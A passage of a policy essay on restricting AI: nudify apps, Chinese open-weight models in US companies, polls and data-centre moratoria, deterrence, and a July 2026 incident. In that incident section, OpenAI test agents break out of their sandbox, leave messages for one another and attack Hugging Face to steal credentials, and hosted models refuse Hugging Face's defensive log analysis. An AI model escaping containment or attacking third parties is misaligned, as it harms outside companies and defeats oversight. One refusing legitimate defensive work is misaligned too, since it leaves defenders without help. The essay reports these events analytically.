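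According to *Deepfake Protection* (2026), a post by the face-recognition software vendor CaraComp, Apple had made its ban explicit by mid-October and added a rule against hiding harmful features from its reviewers. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that researchers found a network of more than 400 apps and websites posing as harmless tools. The deepfake feature appeared only after installation, so a reviewer who tested the app as submitted might never have seen it.

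Apple and Google have treated Grok differently. In *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, Sherman (2026) complains that both stores still carried it in December. Sherman works for UltraViolet, a women's rights group that wants these tools banned. Removing Grok would cut off millions of people who use it for other things and start a fight with Elon Musk, which explains the stores' reluctance. But that reluctance means the rule binds small developers more tightly than large ones.

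Payment companies can act without a court order. In May 2025 Civitai, a website where people share image models, banned models built to imitate real people after pressure from its payment processors. Users had saved copies, and 404 Media later found more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face. Downloading them was free, so payment companies had no payments to stop. Also in May 2025, MrDeepFakes, then the best-known website for sexual deepfakes, closed for good and said that a critical service provider had dropped it.

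Advertising can matter even more for a new app. In early 2025 the researcher Alexios Mantzarlis found that about 90 per cent of visits to one nudify service, Crush AI, came from Facebook and Instagram, where it had run thousands of advertisements. Meta, which owns both, sued the company behind Crush AI that June for repeatedly getting advertisements past its reviewers.

### Has any of this reduced availability?

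Some operators have closed, but it's hard to find evidence that total traffic has fallen. The publication Indicator counted 85 nudify websites in July 2025, which together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. The earlier figure from Chiu's lawsuit was for visits rather than visitors and covered different sites, so the two figures don't show a trend. Nobody seems to have compared places with and without enforcement, as economists did for film piracy.

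The app stores haven't solved the problem. The Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (October 2026) reported that test accounts for a 13-year-old boy could reach 135 nudify apps and download dozens of them with or without parental controls. Apps that the stores removed kept working on the test phones. Earlier that year, researchers had found 38 such apps with 483 million downloads, but the higher count in October may reflect a different search rather than an increase in apps.

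The project puts the 135 apps' combined downloads at 5.5 billion and their revenue at $3.9 billion. Sherman describes this money as Apple's and Google's revenue, but at the usual commission of 15 to 30 per cent, the stores would have kept only about $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion. The totals probably include popular apps that people mostly use for something else, since Sherman counts Grok among the nudify apps. Even so, the stores have been earning money from apps that their own rules forbid, so a fine might make them look harder for such apps.

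### Chinese models inside American companies

Using a Chinese open-weight model is legal for most American businesses, so Airbnb and DoorDash have no reason to hide from the law. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a report that treats the practice as a national risk. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation of lawbreaking in the part of the report it reviewed.

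The report's case studies describe ordinary business use. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Neither company had paid a Chinese developer.

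That makes the use hard to measure. DoorDash's 25 families could have cost as little as $125,000 in total, all of it for computing, and no customs form or invoice would record a Chinese import. The committees' best indicator is Chinese models' 41 per cent share of downloads from the leading model hub over a year, but downloads are a poor guide to use.

The chairmen compare the models to equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress's intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. DoorDash's evidence only partly supports the comparison. The company said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. Alibaba also can't switch off a Qwen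 model that Airbnb has already downloaded.

The better argument is that AI models are harder to find than Huawei equipment. An engineer can see a Huawei radio on a mast, but a company can rename a model, adapt it and build it into something else. The report also cites research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects, a fault that a buyer's normal tests could easily miss. It notes that the Chinese military uses some of the same model families, but this is weaker evidence because anyone can use an open-weight model.

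The chairmen make 12 recommendations. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several, including systematic tests of Chinese models, a ban on using them in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and a standard for recording where models come from. The chairmen also want a strong American alternative. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) describes the worry that companies must otherwise choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. The highest-ranked American open-weight model was then tenth, behind six Chinese models. Amazon released Ergo eleven days later, which should make a restriction easier to obey.

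### Name and shame

The Trump administration has considered a milder measure. Reuters reported on 18 November that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. *Trump administration weighs forcing US companies to disclose Chinese AI model use*, the Jerusalem Post's reprint of the story, calls the idea a "name and shame" campaign. It was unclear whether the plan had much support or would become a formal rule.

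Airbnb's experience suggests that publicity alone may not do much to deter companies from using Chinese models. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, publicly praised Qwen in October 2025 as good, fast and cheap. Thirteen months later the company was still using it, but was now telling Reuters that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it used only a few Chinese ones. Travellers choosing a flat probably don't care which model answers their questions, but investors and business customers might.

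According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, the federal government has used Chinese AI too. A federal website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

### The government as a customer

A government can refuse to buy a product without restricting anyone else's right to use it. The defence law of December 2025 already keeps Chinese AI out of the Pentagon and its contractors' work. In June 2025, MeriTalk reported that members of both parties had introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would extend a similar ban to every federal agency, with exceptions that need approval. Texas, New York, Australia and other governments banned DeepSeek's app from official devices in early 2025. Those bans deal with data going to China and don't necessarily cover DeepSeek's weights on an American server.

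Procurement bans can affect private customers too. A software company that sells to both the Pentagon and supermarkets may drop a Chinese model everywhere to avoid maintaining two versions, as American companies once did with encryption. A company with no government customers can ignore the ban. The chairmen's proposal for critical infrastructure would go further, because it would cover even a power company that sells nothing to the government.

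### Could a warning be enough?

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, argues that a government could keep companies from using or hosting a model even if individuals can download it. This seems right about large companies. Unlike a person with the same file at home, a large company has many employees who would know about a violation, any of whom could report it, and it would be risking prosecution to save money on something it could buy elsewhere.

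Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, predicted that warnings from government agencies about Chinese models would deter regulated firms from using them. A bank that received a warning would expect its examiners to ask about those models. If one later caused a loss, the warning would help customers prove that the bank had known of the risk. Even if no rule had changed, the bank's lawyers might well decide that the savings from using a Chinese model weren't worth it.

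This prediction hasn't had a proper test. In September 2026 three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, and the three most-used models on OpenRouter in October were still Chinese. But the accusation was about how the developers had built their models, and most of OpenRouter's customers have no regulator overseeing them. The response of banks and hospitals, which are regulated, would be a much better test.

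The objection to Ball's scenario is that it amounts to protectionism without legislation. American developers would no longer face cheaper competitors, yet Congress would never have voted on it and companies would have no formal order to challenge in court. American regulators have used their influence over banks this way before. Under Operation Choke Point, which began in 2013, federal officials pressed banks to scrutinize customers such as payday lenders, and lawful businesses complained that they had lost their accounts. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association pursue a claim that a New York regulator had coerced insurers into dropping it because of its views. That ruling limits pressure meant to punish speech, but it would not obviously stop regulators from issuing a warning about security.

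A warning would be easier to defend if the agency published its tests and applied them to American models as well. Congress could also authorise it. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Passing it would answer the complaint about legislation, but not the one about protectionism. But software companies are lobbying the other way. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that their trade group, the Business Software Alliance, wants lawmakers to preserve access to these models because they lower costs across many industries.

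### Whom these rules miss

A teenager who makes fake nudes of a classmate on a home computer doesn't need an app store, a card payment or an advertisement. England's law against creating the images applies to him, but the police will usually find out only if he shows them to somebody else.

Criminals won't disclose their models either, and a rule on which models Airbnb may run would have no effect on them. The House report describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. It also cites an assessment of Z.ai's newest open-weight model, whose refusal rate fell from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent after modifications costing an estimated $4,400.

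Honest companies can also break a rule without knowing it. The public learned that Cursor's Composer 2 was built on a Moonshot model only when an independent developer identified it. Until then, a customer who had promised not to use Chinese AI could have unknowingly broken that promise by using Composer 2. The chairmen's proposed "AI bill of materials" is meant to prevent this by listing the models inside a product. The company that adapts a model would have to disclose it first, because it knows what it downloaded, and everyone further down the supply chain would rely on that disclosure.

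## What has public alarm about AI asked governments to restrict?

Officials and legislators started most of the restrictions on AI described so far, but the wider public is worried too. In 2026 large majorities of Americans told pollsters they wanted compulsory safety rules for AI, and many people voted, petitioned and protested against data centres. The campaign against data centres has produced far more binding rules than the demand for safety rules has.

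### What people told pollsters

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters in the United States on 10 and 11 June, just before the government restricted Fable 5. The institute, which favours stronger regulation, made people choose between pairs of policies.

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Compulsory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
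| Compulsory safety standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's | 66% to 21% |
| A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| Required review of models, or voluntary review | 65% to 22% |
| A local data centre with AI safeguards, or a ban on it | 47% to 38% |

The wording made "no regulation" unattractive, because the standards option mentioned preventing AI from creating biological weapons or evading human control, while the no-regulation option left all responsibility with users. The choice between standards and a ban is more informative, because someone frightened of AI could reasonably have picked either.

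Support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 per cent across eight differently worded questions. It was lowest for national-security testing, which the AI Policy Institute (2026) described in its questionnaire as having government experts check models before release for dangers such as help with cyberattacks.

In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, 89 per cent wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80 per cent wanted the federal government to be able to block a system found to pose a risk. The question about blocking described a system whose risk had already been established, but the government and Anthropic were arguing that week about whether a risk had been established.

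A University of Maryland survey came closest to asking about bans on particular uses. Seventy-nine per cent of respondents favoured requiring AI programs that make decisions to pass a government test for bias, security flaws and legal violations before anyone could use them.

None of these pollsters reported a question that separated hosted models from open-weight ones. The AI Policy Institute asked about export controls on "AI software and hardware" together, although a government can control chips much more easily than files. It found that 86 per cent of respondents wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. A developer can provide one for a hosted model but not for published weights, so the demand, taken literally, would rule out open release of those systems. The question doesn't appear to have mentioned this conflict, so support for an off switch is not evidence of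 opposition to open weights.

### The campaign against data centres

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that in March 71 per cent of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area, including 48 per cent who were strongly opposed. Only 53 per cent opposed a local nuclear power plant. In the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), 65 per cent of about 3,200 adults surveyed opposed "a new data center in your local area" to support AI.

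An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from around the same time as Gallup's found only 49 per cent opposed and 21 per cent in favour. The other 30 per cent took neither side, whereas almost nobody was undecided in Gallup's survey. Much of the difference probably comes from how easy it was in each survey to decline to take a position.

Voters have also acted on these views. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 41 local ballot measures on 3 November, and the side that wanted limits won 40 of them. Voters approved five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoria, among other measures. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding, and towns that hold such votes are probably more hostile to data centres than most. But 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction in an October poll cited by Trapnell (2026) in *Map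 shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*.

Governors have been more cautious than voters. Maine's legislature approved a statewide data center moratorium in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. On 14 July, New York became the first state to impose one when Governor Kathy Hochul paused environmental permits for projects of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). The state legislature had already passed a stricter bill with a 20-megawatt limit. Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that the bill was still on its way to Hochul in early December.

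Texas went further in one respect when Governor Greg Abbott halted new data-centre connections to the state's main grid in August until the grid's operator had audited every project. Casper (2026) reports in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* that more than 1,800 projects were waiting. The operator aimed to finish by December, according to Walton (2026) in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*.

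Some local governments have restricted data centers preemptively. Independence County, Arkansas, has a moratorium through 2031 because of limited water, although nobody had proposed a project there (Data Center Watch, *Briefing 09/24/2026*, 2026). By August, more than 100 local governments had passed bans or restrictions (McGuireWoods, *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*, 2026).

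### Fear of AI, or of the electricity bill?

Most opponents of data centres give local reasons. When Gallup asked them in April to explain their position in their own words, half mentioned the resources that data centres consume, including 18 per cent who mentioned water and 18 per cent who mentioned energy. Sixteen per cent mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth mentioned the quality of local life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining answers were worries about AI itself.

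But people may care about something without mentioning it first. The University of Virginia asked respondents to rate five possible influences on their view, including AI development, and nearly 80 per cent of opponents said all five had mattered. The AI Policy Institute's results also suggest that AI matters to some opponents. Support for banning a local data centre was 57 per cent when the alternative was one built without AI-specific rules, and 38 per cent when the alternative came with safeguards. Those safeguards covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and workers, but not water or power.

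The University of Virginia also asked people who did not support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000. Someone who expected AI to cause a catastrophe would be unlikely to accept that amount, though 22 per cent wanted more than $1 million. Fear of AI seems to strengthen a campaign that is mainly about local harm.

Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would halt new AI data centres nationwide until federal law ensured, among other things, that AI was safe. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who introduced the House version in June, spoke of the "existential harm" that AI poses to society. Her bill had nine co-sponsors, all Democrats, and Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) describes it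 as unlikely to pass.

### Stopped, delayed or moved

The most widely quoted figures combine data center projects that opponents blocked with those they only delayed. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 such projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. The count fell to 45 projects, worth $68 billion, in the next three months, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

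Outright cancellations are rarer. At least 25 projects were cancelled in 2025 because of local opposition, up from six in 2024, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026) reports more than 20 further cancellations in the first quarter of 2026. A vote against a project does not always stop it. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began weeks later.

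Total computing power has kept growing despite all this. Guckes and Bell (2026), in *Data Center Report*, put American spending on data-centre construction at $81.5 billion for the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The 25 projects cancelled in 2025 would have used 4.7 gigawatts, about 4 per cent of the 106 gigawatts that analysts expect American data centres to need by 2035.

Nobody seems to have traced how many cancelled projects reappeared elsewhere, but local officials expect projects to move. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a data centre just across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. New York is also easy for developers to avoid. Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale* puts the New York–New Jersey market's working capacity at 657 megawatts at the end of 2025, compared with Virginia's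 11,275.

Moving a blocked project still takes time, and developers have little spare space meanwhile. In the main North American markets, only 1.4 per cent of capacity was vacant in the first half of 2026, according to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE* (2026). Blocking a project therefore probably delays some computing power and moves the rest elsewhere.

Moving data centre projects elsewhere will become harder if the largest markets close at the same time, much as British blocks on pirate sites worked better when they covered many sites at once. In September the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres, voted to pause new applications. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports an estimate of how much load the Texas halt could delay. The estimate may be too high, because the Texas grid operator was considering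 requests for 474 gigawatts, more than four times the national demand forecast for 2035, and many of those projects would never have been built.

### What alarmed officials

The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came from a private warning to officials, not from public pressure. A week after the order, Verasight asked people whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge the model's safety, and 56 per cent said they didn't know enough about the situation. Thirty per cent chose the government and 14 per cent chose Anthropic.

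Officials feared hacking and foreign military intelligence, while the public's local campaigns were about water, power and noise. Officials could also use existing export powers without persuading anyone first. Voters who wanted compulsory review of models had no comparable power, and in September they got a voluntary accord with six companies instead.

Some in the administration see opposition to data centres as the danger. President Trump has accused communities that block projects of choosing poverty, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). When Kimi K3 appeared in July, David Sacks, then co-chair of the president's science council, called its performance "concerning" and called for fewer American restrictions. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* reports that he listed bans on data centres and government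 approval of new models as ways to lose the AI race. Other officials discussed sanctions in response to the model.

### Five alarms compared

| Case | What set off the alarm | Target | How soon | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Intelligence agencies and police feared losing access to messages | Exports of strong encryption | Controls predated PGP; the PGP investigation began two years after its release | Most limits ended in January 2000 |
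| File sharing | Tens of millions of people copied songs without paying | Napster and its index | Lawsuit within months; shutdown after about two years | Napster's free service never returned, but others replaced it |
| Gun files | Plans for a printable pistol | Defense Distributed's website | Days | Federal limits on open posting remain, in a changed form |
| Fable 5 | A reported way around its safeguards | Foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Three days after release | 18 days |
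| Kimi K3 | Strong performance at a low price, and alleged distillation | Moonshot and its American business partners | Threats within 11 days | No restriction took effect |

Officials or an industry led the push for restriction in all five cases. Two of the cases included measures the public opposed, the Clipper chip and, in 2012, an anti-piracy bill. Data centres are unusual because the public is demanding the restriction and the federal government is resisting it.

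The speed of a restriction is a poor predictor of how long it will last. The Fable 5 order was fast and complete but lasted less than three weeks. Limits on gun files have lasted in some form since 2013, although people often get around them. One likely reason for the difference is that large American companies wanted to sell encryption and AI, while hardly any business depended on printable guns. Five cases are too few to establish this as a rule.

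### Visible targets and enforceable ones

Critics often complain that alarm-driven laws target what people can see instead of what a government can control. The gun cases support this complaint. Officials went after the Liberator's files within days, when it was already too late to recall them, and New York did not require filters in 3D printers until 13 years later.

In other cases, restrictions on the visible target could be enforced. The public knew about Three Mile Island, and the regulator could keep its undamaged reactor shut. Napster was both the best-known file-sharing service and the easiest to shut down. The Fable 5 case is the reverse of what the complaint describes, since hardly anyone outside a few companies and agencies had seen the flaw, and the order took effect within hours.

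Data centres are as visible as reactors and nearly as easy to stop, because a county can refuse a permit and the building can't be copied. Restricting them suits the aim of protecting a town's water or limiting noise, but it suits the aim of restraining AI much less well. If each H100 chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a data centre just below New York's 50-megawatt limit could hold about 33,000 chips. Those chips could complete the example training run described earlier, of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, in about ten days. Moratoria on new buildings also don't affect models already running in old ones, or weights that people have downloaded.

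The polls also suggest that the public cares about more than what it can see. Voters preferred rules on developers to a ban by three to one, and a law can do most before release if it applies to developers. But agreeing with a pollster takes no effort, and people who want to do more have fewer ways to oppose a model release than a data centre. Opponents of a proposed data centre can attend a public hearing and vote out the council, options they lack when a model is released. Turner Lee and West (2026) argue in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* that governments still need to hold the companies accountable.

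The Sanders bill would halt data centre construction until Congress passed AI safeguards, giving companies that needed new data centres a reason to accept those safeguards. According to w.media's *Bernie, AOC propose AI data center moratorium bill* (2026), the bill would also restrict exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards, which would make it harder for companies to build abroad instead. It would still do little to restrain a developer like Moonshot, which can train on chips already outside the United States and publish the resulting model.

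## Is a restriction worth having if determined people can evade it?

Whether people can evade a restriction matters less than who evades it and how much of the harm those people would have caused. Moonshot can train its models outside the United States, a gun hobbyist in New Jersey can get files from a friend, and a British film fan can use a VPN. Opponents of a restriction often treat examples like these as proof that it is useless, but drivers break speed limits every day, and hardly anyone concludes that roads would be just as safe without the limits.

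### Raising the price of breaking a rule

In the 1990s many internet enthusiasts thought governments could not regulate the internet, because data crossed borders unseen and anyone could move a website abroad. In *The Internet and the Abiding Significance of Territorial Sovereignty*, the law professor Jack Goldsmith (1998) answered that a government still controls the people, companies and equipment inside its territory. It can penalise local users or make local internet providers block foreign material. Some people will still get the material, but they will have to spend more money or time, or take more risk. For Goldsmith, a regulation is effective if these added burdens reduce the activity to an acceptable level, and people with different values will disagree about what is acceptable.

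In *Code 2.0*, Lawrence Lessig (2006) applies similar reasoning to the encryption controls, which did not stop the code but held back law-abiding companies such as Netscape and IBM. "Locks can be picked," he writes, "but that does not mean locks are useless." He expects governments to gain power over software as companies replace volunteers in writing it, because companies have more to lose. His argument applies well to AI developers until they publish their weights.

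Goldsmith and Tim Wu developed the argument in their 2006 book *Who Controls the Internet?*. One of their cases is Sealand, a disused platform in the North Sea where a company tried to run servers beyond any government's reach. Gannon explains in *The Middle Lane on the Information Superhighway* that the company still needed card companies, telephone companies and internet providers to reach its customers. A foreign company that sold access to a banned model would need them too. A foreign website that gave the weights away would not need the card companies.

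Kerr (2007) objects in *Enforcing Law Online* that Goldsmith and Wu picked cases that suited their argument. He lists nine cases in which the law had largely failed, including spam, which made up about two-thirds of e-mail, and online gambling, which was illegal in every American state but took in about $6 billion. He thinks a law's success depends partly on how much compliance it needs. Copyright law works if artists and publishers sell enough to keep producing, whereas Chinese censorship fails if millions of people get around it.

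By that test, a rule against fake nudes can do a lot of good even if many people break it, but a rule to prevent an engineered pandemic needs almost complete compliance. Kerr also expects the general public to be easier to regulate than dedicated wrongdoers, who may find a way past each new obstacle.

### Catching people or punishing them harder

A government can make lawbreaking riskier by catching more offenders or punishing them more severely. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes from his reviews of the research that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. In one randomised trial, the imminent threat of even a short jail term gave people a strong incentive to pay overdue court fines.

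Longer sentences had much weaker effects. A programme in Richmond, Virginia, that exposed felons to far harsher federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent deterrent effect. Young people in Florida did not noticeably commit fewer crimes on turning 18, when the penalties rise sharply. But under California's "three strikes" law, arrest rates were about 20 per cent lower among people who faced 25 years or more for their next serious conviction than among similar people who did not. The researchers who measured this still thought the cost of imprisoning people for so long probably far exceeded the benefit.

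Nagin suggests that people can lose their jobs and the respect of their families because of an arrest, whatever sentence follows. The certainty of being caught deters people only if it brings some unpleasant consequence, but that consequence need not be extreme.

These studies are mostly about conventional crime, so they are only indirect evidence about software. Still, New Jersey's penalty of five to ten years in prison for sharing gun files probably won't deter someone who believes the police will never identify him. A harsh penalty for misusing AI probably also won't deter someone who runs a downloaded model at home and leaves no record with anyone else. A company that hosts a model has account and payment details that can help investigators identify users. A modest penalty backed by those records may therefore deter more misuse than a harsh one that courts rarely impose.

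### A thousand would-be misusers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 1,000 people want to misuse a model. Of these, 900 are casual and will mostly give up if it becomes a nuisance, and 100 are determined. A restriction stops 80 per cent of the casual group and 5 per cent of the determined group:

- **Casual:** 900 × 0.80 = 720 people
- **Determined:** 100 × 0.05 = 5 people
- **Total:** 725 people

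If everyone would have done the same amount of harm, harm falls by 72.5 per cent. But suppose that the determined group would have caused 90 per cent of it. The reduction is then

(0.10 × 0.80) + (0.90 × 0.05) = 0.125,

or 12.5 per cent, even though the restriction has stopped the same 725 people.

| Determined group's share of the harm | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|
| 10% | 72.5% |
| 50% | 42.5% |
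| 90% | 12.5% |
| 99% | 5.75% |

When the determined group causes 90 per cent of the original harm, each of its members does 81 times as much harm as a casual misuser. Stopping ten more of them would reduce the original harm by another 9 percentage points, while stopping all 180 of the remaining casual misusers would reduce it by only 2. A government in that position would do better to look for the determined people than to make the general restriction stricter.

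A restriction that prevents only a small percentage of the damage can still have a large benefit if the potential damage is large enough. Preventing 12.5 per cent of $10 billion in damage saves $1.25 billion, while preventing 72.5 per cent of $1 billion saves only $725 million. Someone who supports a restriction on a catastrophic risk, even though some people can evade it, isn't necessarily mistaken about how well it works.

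The example also assumes that the two groups act separately. But one determined person can strip out a model's safeguards and publish the result, or build an app around it, and casual users can then evade the restriction with almost no effort. Friction will keep deterring them only if model hubs, app stores and payment companies keep removing these ready-made versions.

### Which misuses fit the example?

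Fake nudes of classmates and colleagues are probably closest to the top row of the table. Many people make them, most have little technical skill, and each typically targets a few victims. The harm to a victim can be severe, but a small group of users probably doesn't cause most of the total harm. Making the apps harder to find and pay for should therefore prevent much of that harm.

Serious hacking looks more like the 90 per cent row. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, describes Scattered Spider, a loose community of mostly young hackers whom the US Justice Department links to more than 100 break-ins and more than $100 million in ransom payments. In 2025 several security firms estimated that only two to four people were driving its activities. A restriction that discouraged only other members, even hundreds of them, would have missed those few. Uren hopes that recent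 arrests and prison sentences will quiet the group for a while, which is consistent with Nagin's emphasis on catching offenders.

An engineered pandemic is the extreme case, because very few people would want to start one and a single success could kill millions. But determined people aren't always competent, and someone who badly wants to make a virus but has no training in biology might depend heavily on a model's help. Withholding that help could stop more than 5 per cent of such people. This is one reason to filter dangerous biology out of training data, even though experts could manage without the model.

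AI may also let unskilled people carry out attacks that used to require an expert. Casual misusers would then cause a larger share of the harm, and restrictions that only make misuse inconvenient would become more useful.

### What defenders can do with a delay

A restriction that eventually fails can still give people time to prepare. Open-weight models have tended to gain strong hacking skills some months after closed ones. In the meantime, companies can give their best models to defenders first, as Anthropic does through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme, Daybreak. Uren reports that in July 2026 the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, disclosed 442 flaws in three days. AI tools had probably found them, though nobody had confirmed this.

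After a flaw is found, the developers have to write a fix, called a patch, and everyone who uses the software has to install it. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* examined serious flaws that attackers were known to be using. Once a patch was available, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of these flaws, and about 8 per cent remained unfixed after a year. At that rate, a delay of four to seven months is long enough for organisations to fix most of the flaws that already had patches when it began.

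Two months can be too short for organizations to install a security patch. Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows in March 2017, and on 12 May the WannaCry malware used that flaw to attack more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals that had not installed the patch.

Both examples predate the recent surge in AI-discovered flaws. Companies now have far more patches to install, and attackers can use a model like GLM-5.3 to turn patches into attacks on unpatched software. Keeping that ability from the public for a few months is most useful if companies install patches quickly in that time, and many would have to change their habits to do so.

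Delay is worth much less when defenders can't use the time. The June order against Anthropic also delayed the defenders in Project Glasswing. Some equipment, such as old internet routers, no longer receives patches. No patch can protect a teenager from fake nudes, although a school could use the time to decide how it will respond.

In biology, developing a defence may take longer than the delay a restriction provides. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to approval, which was exceptionally fast. Nobody can start making a specific vaccine against a virus that does not exist yet. Governments could still use a few months to improve surveillance for new diseases or to require companies that sell custom DNA to check their orders.

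### The models that would not help Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were working as agents with reduced safeguards, inside systems meant to keep them off the internet. One test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these 198 tasks broke out through an internal server that supplied software packages. They also used the server to leave messages for one another, and then looked for answers on other companies' systems.

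On 11 July the agents exploited two previously unknown flaws in the way Hugging Face processed datasets. Over that weekend they stole credentials and spread through several of Hugging Face's internal systems. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed but believed the test would also check how they had solved the tasks. The test did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

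Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. It first sent the material to leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) quotes a later post in which Hugging Face named the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours a job that would usually have taken days. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

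David Sacks concluded that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models handle without difficulty. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that defenders in the middle of an incident can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code. His business depends on open models, but his point can be judged apart from that interest. Hugging Face was more careful than Sacks, saying in its disclosure that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

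The incident is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct urgent and lawful work, but weaker evidence that they fail to stop attackers. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it published its account, which contrasted the company's blocked requests with an attacker bound by no usage policy. In fact, OpenAI had reduced the safeguards itself for a test, and no criminal had evaded those on a public model.

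A ban on Chinese open-weight models would not have prevented the attack either. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) points out that the model ran on American chips in an American data centre for an American company.

The incident also shows how a defender can waste time. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who responded to a related security problem on 5 July did not understand how serious this was. OpenAI restarted the hacking tests a few days before the break-in.

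Hugging Face advises other companies to prepare for an attack by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves. This makes sense for companies with their own AI hardware. Smaller companies would benefit more if providers of hosted models verified security teams in advance and relaxed the safeguards for them. Verification after an attack has begun would probably come too late.

### What lawful users pay

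A restriction on a widely used model mostly affects people who don't intend to misuse it. Chatham House argues that a British ban on Chinese open-weight models would most hurt companies that can't afford the largest American developers' prices. It cites an estimate by the venture-capital firm a16z that about 80 per cent of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones. Venture-capital firms benefit when the startups they fund can use cheap models, and the estimate excludes startups that use only closed models. Still, a ban would raise some startups' costs.

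Restricting open models also has drawbacks that aren't financial. Brookings notes that a search-and-rescue drone may not be able to wait even a few tens of milliseconds for an answer from a distant data centre, or may lose its connection altogether. It needs a model on board, so a closed model that runs only in the cloud won't work. Researchers also lose the chance to examine how a model works.

Suppose the restriction in the invented example costs each of a million lawful users $20 a year, or $20 million in total. If it prevents 72.5 per cent of the harm, it pays for itself once the misuse would otherwise cause about $28 million of damage a year. If it prevents only 12.5 per cent, the damage has to reach $160 million. Real costs are spread less evenly, since most users might notice nothing while a few lose a product they have spent years building. Exempting those few could be worth more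 than a small saving for everyone else.

### Does misuse just move elsewhere?

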